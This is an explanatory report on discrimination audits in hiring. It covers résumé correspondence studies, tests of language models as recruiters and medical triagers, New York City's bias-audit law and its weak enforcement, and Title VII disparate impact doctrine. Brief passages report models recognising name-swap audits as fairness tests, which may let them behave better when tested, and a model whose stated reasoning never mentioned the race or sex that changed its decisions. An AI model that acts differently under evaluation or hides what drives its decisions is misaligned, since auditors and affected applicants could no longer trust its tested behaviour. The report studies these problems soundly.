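That experiment measured the labor market as a whole, since it sent only a few résumés to each ad. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), wanted to know which companies discriminate. They sent the 83,000 applications mentioned earlier to as many as 125 jobs at each of 108 large firms, with four Black-named and four white-named applications per job. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

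Firms varied widely around this average. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating, with at most 5% of them expected to be wrongly identified. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but only because some firms favored men and others favored women.

The 2.1-point gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. But that rule screens for disparate impact. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race affect the decision has engaged in disparate treatment, however small the gap. They are unsure whether a paired test alone would be enough to win a lawsuit.

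### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models and found disparities in both directions. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that found a bias similar to the human one. The experiment used three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added different names to 554 résumés, then selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names were never favored over white men's.

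These percentages count tests and don't measure how large the gaps were. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how common a name is.

Chat models have mostly shown the opposite disparity, at least on gender. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each applicant's experience, education, skills and name, so the groups were equally qualified on average, though the résumés were not exact pairs.

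| Applicants | Average score, compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 below white applicants, so pooling the sexes would have nearly hidden the penalty for Black men. The researchers later extended the study to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), all five models favored women and most penalized Black men.

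Other studies have similar findings for women but not for race. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favored both women and non-white candidates.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on race and 13 on gender, using postings for entry-level jobs and asking only for a yes or no. Some of their results were:

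| Model | Race gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points, favoring white names | 1.92 points, favoring men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points, favoring Black names | 2.12 points, favoring women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 points, favoring Black names | 0.18 points, favoring women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points, favoring Black names | 0.03 points, favoring women |
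| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.14 points, favoring Black names | 0.11 points, favoring men |

The gaps for GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, and Gemini's gender gap are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in favor of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favor of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations. They suggest that developers' efforts to correct older biases pushed models past neutral, and that later efforts brought them back. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that the later stages of training are responsible. The idea is plausible, but the older generation in this comparison consists of one model, and neither study tested the same model before and after those stages.

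### Why the tests disagree

GPT-3.5 favored women when An and colleagues asked it for scores, but men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. The résumés, prompts and perhaps the model versions also differed, so the answer format may not have caused the reversal. An employer who had read only one of these studies would have expected the wrong gender to be favored in the other use.

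A third kind of output, salary estimates, again favors men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $60,000, that is roughly $590 to $1,690 a year. The same models' job recommendations tilted only slightly toward management for men.

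However, the male and female versions also differed in how they described the applicant. Keita and colleagues used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, as real references often do. In a smaller test of four models, they gave both versions the same descriptions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when the models were told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

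Adding realistic detail to a prompt can reveal bias that a simpler prompt doesn't. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no gap with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. The prompts were then expanded with a company's name, location and description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones, despite the same instructions. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates and women.

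Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page, the most obvious possible cause of the racial gap, made little difference. Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed the gap. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, though this test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An audit of one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves after an employer edits the job instructions.

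Reading a model's stated reasons doesn't help much in detecting bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of these cases.

### Hiring, lending and triage on 2026 models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied the format of the question while keeping everything else fixed. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They wanted to check an earlier finding from charitable aid, where models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side.

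One study used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, added 40 names to them, and made 40,726 requests. Each model rated profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, profiles with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the difference in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points.

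The evidence is strongest for hiring. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. They could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a difference as large as the 0.067 positions reported in the aid study. A bank can't conclude much about rankings of its loan applicants, particularly as all the lending results rest on 12 credit files.

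Order mattered at least as much as race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, so an audit that always put white names first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias. The researchers nearly made a related mistake in a side experiment. Black names seemed to do 0.32 points worse after a change of wording, but the Black and white names in that subset had come with different applications. Among applications that appeared with both Black and white names, the difference was 0.01.

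### Medical decisions

In tests of pain treatment, the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 made different decisions depending on the patient's combination of race and sex. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, repeated the tests with 17 newer models in 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, and presented each case with eight different patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name.

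None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. Pain ratings for every group were equivalent to those for white men to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less reassuring, because the results from an initial study of four models were compatible with differences of about 20 percentage points. The few gaps that remained significant after correction within a single model favored Black patients.

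The choice of model made a much bigger difference. The same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. But models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models acting as clinical agents, in which repeating an identical prompt changed the action 2.5% to 23.7% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so subtracting the second range from the first wouldn't isolate the effect of gender. Still, if 10% of decisions change, all of those changes could be noise, so an auditor needs to repeat the unchanged case and check whether changing the gender mostly shifts decisions in one direction.

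Changing only race may miss racial disparities that arise through other details. In one triage audit that used patients' actual outcomes, mentioning homelessness or a psychiatric history led models to reprioritize patients in harmful ways, while changing the patient's race didn't. If one racial group is more often homeless, that group can still get worse care from a model that passes every test that changes only race.

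### What agents do, and what they ask for

*AgentFairBench* tests decisions under conditions meant to resemble an agent's work. Each invented profile comes in six versions, one each for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. Depending on the condition, the model decides directly, reasons first, simulates a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or indicates whether to request one more piece of information. But each test is a single request to a language model, which takes no actions and doesn't receive the extra information.

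The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first had to correct an earlier draft, which had divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two identical runs and treated the resulting ratio of 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. But for random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the range of six is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six values with two.

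With a corrected test, four of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition showed a significant difference, all of them in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the white men and 64.6% of the Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77. This was the only ratio of the 34 below 0.8, and it comes from only 24 profiles. More elaborate conditions didn't generally increase the disparities.

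An agent could also disadvantage people by requiring more evidence from them for the same decision. In the hiring test, Haiku asked for more information about 16.7% of Black women, 13.3% of Black men, 10.0% of white men, and 8.3% of each of the other groups. The differences weren't significant (p = 0.78), and neither were those in lending or triage. But the hiring test had only 60 requests per group, too few to settle whether Haiku requires more evidence from some groups than others. By the earlier sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 240 independent cases per group to reliably detect a real difference between 8.3% and 16.7%.

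### Objections to testing with names

A name can suggest social class, age or nationality as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan dealt with age by choosing names given to babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. For class, they compared callback rates for first names with the education of the mothers who chose those names, and found little relationship. If employers were using names to guess at poverty, a better neighborhood might have helped Black-named applicants more than white-named ones, but it didn't.

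This reply doesn't necessarily apply to language models, which may have learned different associations. *AgentFairBench* checked how a model read the names used in its test and found that the model's guesses about social class tracked its guesses about race. The paper concludes that the test measures a reaction to everything a name conveys. The result still matters to an applicant named Lakisha, who loses the interview whichever association is responsible, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

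Results can also depend on which names are used. If Jamal is the only Black name in a test, the effect of race can't be separated from the effect of that particular name. *AgentFairBench* used five names per group, and in one hiring condition, dropping a single name moved the average spread between groups by 3.3 points, more than any of the significant gaps in scores. Using many names helps, as does trying other signals. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and listed an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, though the two sets of colleges differ in more than race.

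A more serious worry is that models may recognize the test and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates whose profiles were identical except for names associated with different races. The models ranked all four equal every time. When asked later, in an open question, what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked all four equal every time when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties may just be a response to the identical text.

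To hide the test's purpose, the researchers mixed profiles of different quality and balanced the names across many sets. Only 2% of answers to the open question then mentioned a fairness test. When models chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked fairness for 70% of these sets, but they also picked it for 74% of sets with no racial contrast, so the list probably prompted the answer. The disguised rankings showed no significant racial gap either, so the models' recognition of the test is unlikely to explain the whole null result in hiring. The risk of recognition is still a good reason to distrust any test that puts identical applications side by side.

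Many of these effects are small, but even an average penalty of 0.3 points out of 100 can matter because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. That average could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing, and anyone who fell from 80 to 75 would miss a cutoff of 80. An and colleagues estimated that, at that cutoff, the share of Black men who pass would fall by 1.4 percentage points, or 14,000 people for every million who apply. VoxDev estimates that across the American labor force, about 150,000 Black men would lose out, while 820,000 white women and 190,000 Black women would gain. Those totals only illustrate the scale, because they assume that all employers use the same model and cutoff.

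## New York City's required audits of hiring tools

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes it illegal to use certain hiring and promotion tools without a yearly audit of how often they favor each race and sex. It doesn't require employers to run paired tests. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, so most of the evidence on mandatory parity audits comes from New York.

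### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if an employer uses this output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rule that implements the law limits that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
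- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

If an employer combines a software score with an interview and a work sample, the law applies when the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not when all three count equally. The law also doesn't formally cover a recruiter who looks at the score and then makes up her own mind. In the University of Washington experiment, however, people who were free to decide for themselves mostly copied the advice they saw.

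The law applies only to jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to an office there. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says that software used to find people who haven't yet applied and invite them to apply doesn't need an audit.

### What employers have to do

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, an independent auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The rule includes an example audit with 23 ratios. The lowest is 0.789, for Native American women, because the tool selected only 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

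The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the rates, the ratios, the size of each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough for job applicants. The notice must let candidates ask for an alternative selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

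The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so an employer that did so for 250 days could owe roughly $125,000 to $374,000. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation.

All these penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool recommends half the men and a tenth of the women complies if it publishes the women's ratio of 0.20, but it could still lose a discrimination case. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* makes this point about New York State's human rights law, which legislators have amended to cover disparate impact.

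### Why scoring tools can pass at the median

Some tools score applicants and let the employer set the cutoff. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The trouble is that few employers interview exactly the top half. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women as follows:

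| Applicants above the cutoff | Men | Women | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 (the median) | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Top 250 | 170 (28%) | 80 (20%) | 0.71 |
| Top 100 | 75 (12.5%) | 25 (6.25%) | 0.50 |

Suppose women are as likely as men to score above the median, but those who do tend to score only a little above it. The published ratio would be 1.00, even if an employer that interviewed the 100 highest scorers picked women half as often as men. Conversely, a tool with a low ratio at the median may do little harm at an employer that rejects only the weakest few applicants.

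A vendor's customers use many different cutoffs, and the median has the advantage of giving a single figure that the vendor can't adjust to look better. But an auditor could also report the ratio at several cutoffs. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. They also cite a 2023 critique by Filippi and colleagues, who proposed alternative measures that take better account of cutoffs and depend less on how the scores are distributed.

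### Pooled data, test data and the 2% exclusion

An audit should normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's use on real candidates. Several employers can pool their records in one audit, even if the jobs aren't similar. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide large gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. It also means the audit on an employer's website may include few or none of that employer's decisions.

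Gerchick and colleagues found that audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The law may well allow that, but a reader can't tell from JetBlue's report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source was unclear in the other 9%. Some auditors had made up the applicants' scores with Python's random-number function `random.uniform`. If every group's scores come from the same random distribution,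 the ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule's example has 2,571 people in its combined race and sex categories, so the cutoff is about 51 people. Three groups are smaller than that, including the 17 Native American women. An auditor who left out those three would publish an audit with no ratio below 0.8.

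The exclusion depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. A rate based on 17 people does warrant caution, but in a pooled audit of a million applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 15,000, which is more than enough for a precise estimate. In practice, the omitted groups were often Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives.

### What 116 audits reported

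Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organizations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, so the 44 reports contained 116 audits.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
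| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use found, though the law requires it | 86% |
| Job or position not identified | 62% |

Each audit contains many ratios, so the first figure doesn't mean that half the tools are biased. *Null Compliance* examined 386 ratios from 13 earlier reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because if each of 23 ratios in an audit independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one. Many of the groups are also small enough for chance to produce a low ratio.

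All of the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex, not sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Ratios above 1 should be impossible, since the rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. They mostly arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so even the simplest part of the audit was inconsistent across reports.

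### How much the missing data could matter

Several audits lacked demographic data for well over half of their applicants. To see how much this could change the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds like those described earlier. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to it, and that the tool had either rejected them all or selected them all. In the worked example, with 100 more applicants of unknown sex, this puts the women's ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. The earlier range, 0.66 to 1.01, was slightly narrower because it used the number of applicants of unknown sex the model had recommended, which New York doesn't require employers to publish.

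On these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the worked example, 40 of the 100 would then be women, and the women's ratio would be 0.73 if the model had rejected all 40.

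The two percentages show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to support a claim that a tool is fair, but they don't estimate how many tools have an adverse impact. Companies have still claimed that their tools are fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. An audit based entirely on test data used a dashboard that marked every result green.

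### Employers that publish nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the comparison overstates the shortfall, but the law very likely requires audits from more than ten of these companies.

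An employer decides for itself whether its software substantially assists its decisions, and it doesn't have to publish its conclusion or reasons. If its website has no audit, there are at least three possible explanations: it doesn't use such software, it has concluded that the law doesn't apply, or it is breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They found only 13 audit reports and 13 candidate notices, often in different parts of employers' websites.

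Some employers have responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This helps applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software are less biased than it was.

Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because publishing a low ratio may help a rejected applicant sue, and an employer that publishes nothing risks a penalty only if the city investigates. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

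### Weak enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said the department hadn't received a significant number of complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the enforcement was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports one likely reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain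 to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, audits hiring tools and could gain business from stricter enforcement.)

Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because applicants who never received a notice may not know that software assessed them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the posting of results. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing.

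The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that publish nothing facing little enforcement.

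The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department. These changes could lead to stricter enforcement, but as of early December 2026 the city doesn't appear to have announced a fine under the audit law. The department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment to the 2023 rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

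### The case for keeping a law like this

Supporters can point out that before the law, applicants had almost no way to learn how these tools treated different groups. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* credits the law with making employers account publicly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. Although many of the published audits are poor, they let outsiders find the random test data and calculate the bounds. The law also requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, which can reveal a gap that separate figures for race and sex would hide.

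The lack of a minimum ratio can be defended. A low ratio can be justified, so a fixed minimum would penalize some sound tools along with the biased ones. It would also encourage employers to manipulate their numbers, perhaps by choosing favorable data or by selecting people carelessly to equalize the rates. Disclosure leaves the question of justification to discrimination law, which allows evidence about the job.

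That defense works only if the disclosures are informative and employers actually make them. The worst weaknesses have fairly simple remedies, several of which Gerchick and colleagues propose. Employers could register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city could keep every audit in one public place. Auditors could publish bounds for missing data and ratios at the cutoffs employers actually use. The city could also require employers to register their reasons for claiming an exemption, so that it could check decisions that now go unrecorded.

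Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's law but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there can choose whether to test their tools for bias, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider the testing.

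## Disparate impact in United States employment law

New York's audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a rejected applicant who wants to challenge a low ratio in court must sue under discrimination law. The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 2025, the executive branch has been dismantling its own rules and guidance on disparate impact under Title VII, but Congress hasn't changed the statute.

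### The three-step test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives.

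*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made such cases harder to win. The Court left workers with the burden of persuading a judge that a practice had no business justification. Congress overrode that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII. The test has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes from the statute:

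1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same purpose as well with a smaller disparity.

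According to the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, evidence that the practice predicts job performance would, for example, satisfy the second step.

### What an audit contributes to each step

A bias audit mainly helps with the first step. The workers in *Wards Cove* had compared an Alaskan salmon company's mostly nonwhite cannery workers with its mostly white employees in other jobs. The Court held that this comparison wasn't enough because it didn't tie the imbalance to any particular practice. An audit of the model in the worked example is better evidence because it compares 600 men and 400 women who applied for the same job and went through the same screen, and it finds a gap that chance would rarely produce.

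The cause of a disparity may still be unclear if the model is only one part of the process. If recruiters look at the model's score, read the résumé and record only a final yes or no, an audit of those decisions measures the combined effect of the software and the recruiters. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, but only if the person suing shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. If the employer logs the model's recommendation separately from the recruiter's decision, an auditor can tell which one produced the disparity.

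Selection rates are no help with the second step, because they contain no information about the job. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 ask employers for a validation study, which can take three forms:

- Criterion-related: data show that scores predict important parts of job performance.
- Content: the test is a fair sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists.
- Construct: the test measures a trait that matters for doing the job well.

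The employer in the worked example would probably offer a criterion-related study, since its model agrees perfectly with the managers' ratings. The women could answer with *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), in which the Supreme Court rejected a validation study that relied on supervisors' vague rankings. Their case would be stronger with evidence that these particular ratings were wrong, such as a blind re-rating of the files.

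An auditor who can retrain the model may also help with the third step. Suppose new assessors re-rate the files, and a model trained on the new labels recommends 300 men and 200 women, all of them qualified. The women's impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.00, and the employer gets 40 more good candidates. An employer that refused to switch would have trouble defending the old model. Obermeyer and colleagues produced this kind of evidence about hospitals when they compared models that predicted cost with one that predicted illness.

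An impact ratio can't prove a violation on its own. A fire department whose strength test has a ratio of 0.50 can win a disparate impact case if the test measures whether applicants can lift what the job requires and no equally effective test would have a smaller gap. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 could lose if its sample is large and its screen is unrelated to the job.

### The Justice Department's argument

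Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the commission interprets them. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered on June 9 that they are not. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

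1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race. It doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, so a neutral law may affect one race more than another.
2. The government can't do indirectly what it can't do directly, so it may not pressure private employers into making decisions based on race.
3. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others. If unequal effects alone create liability, employers will protect themselves by adjusting their choices to even out the numbers, and those are decisions based on race.
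4. Under that interpretation, Title VII would be unconstitutional.
5. If a statute has another plausible reading that avoids the constitutional problem, that reading is the right one.
6. Title VII has such a reading. Courts can use disparities to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and impose liability only for those.

The office then derives a limit for each step of the test.

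| Step | What the statute requires | What the office would require |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The person suing shows that a particular practice causes it | The same, with specific facts from the start of the case that separate the practice from outside causes and the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | The practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and courts presume this of aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements |
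| Alternative | The employer refuses an alternative with less disparate impact | The person suing proves that the alternative works just as well and costs no more, and loses if either point is reasonably debatable |

Under these limits, the women in the worked example would probably lose. An unbroken work record is plausibly relevant to a job, so the employer wouldn't need a validation study. Re-rating 1,000 files also costs money, and the office thinks an employer that rejects a costlier alternative is far more likely to be avoiding the cost than discriminating.

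An audit would still have some use, because the office accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, including in "pattern or practice" cases. The office also insists that disparate impact protects majority groups on the same terms as minorities, so white applicants could have challenged the four pymetrics positions that had adverse impact on them.

The office's main example for the third premise is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outperformed other candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office takes the case as proof that the threat of liability pushes employers toward decisions based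 on race. But the case also shows that the law already penalized employers who gave in to that pressure without good grounds.

The sixth premise relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, presents the opinion as a call for the Court to update *Griggs* in the same way.

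This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court found the employer liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that those findings were doubtful, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The office may be right about Duke Power, but the Court's stated reasoning didn't depend on doubting those findings.

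The Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is related to "the position in question". This is an obstacle to presuming that background checks and aptitude tests are related to any job, because that presumption would return to workers much of the burden of proof that Congress lifted when it overrode *Wards Cove*.

### Kim and Johnson's reply

Law professors Pauline Kim of Washington University in St. Louis and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia responded in *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. Their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), mainly disputes the third premise. They deny that disparate impact law requires racial proportionality and say the office has no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. The office itself quotes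 a provision stating that Title VII doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Kim and Johnson also argue that the 1991 text is within Congress's powers and consistent with decades of Supreme Court decisions.

The third premise is partly an empirical claim, and the pymetrics data are relevant to it. The office is probably right that virtually every practice affects some group, if any difference counts. But the usual tests disregard small or uncertain differences, and by those tests most of the pymetrics positions with enough data showed no adverse impact.

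However, pymetrics had already discarded models that failed the four-fifths rule on past players, so adverse impact might have been more common without that check. The check also illustrates the office's concern, because the company compared selection rates by race and used the results to decide which models to release.

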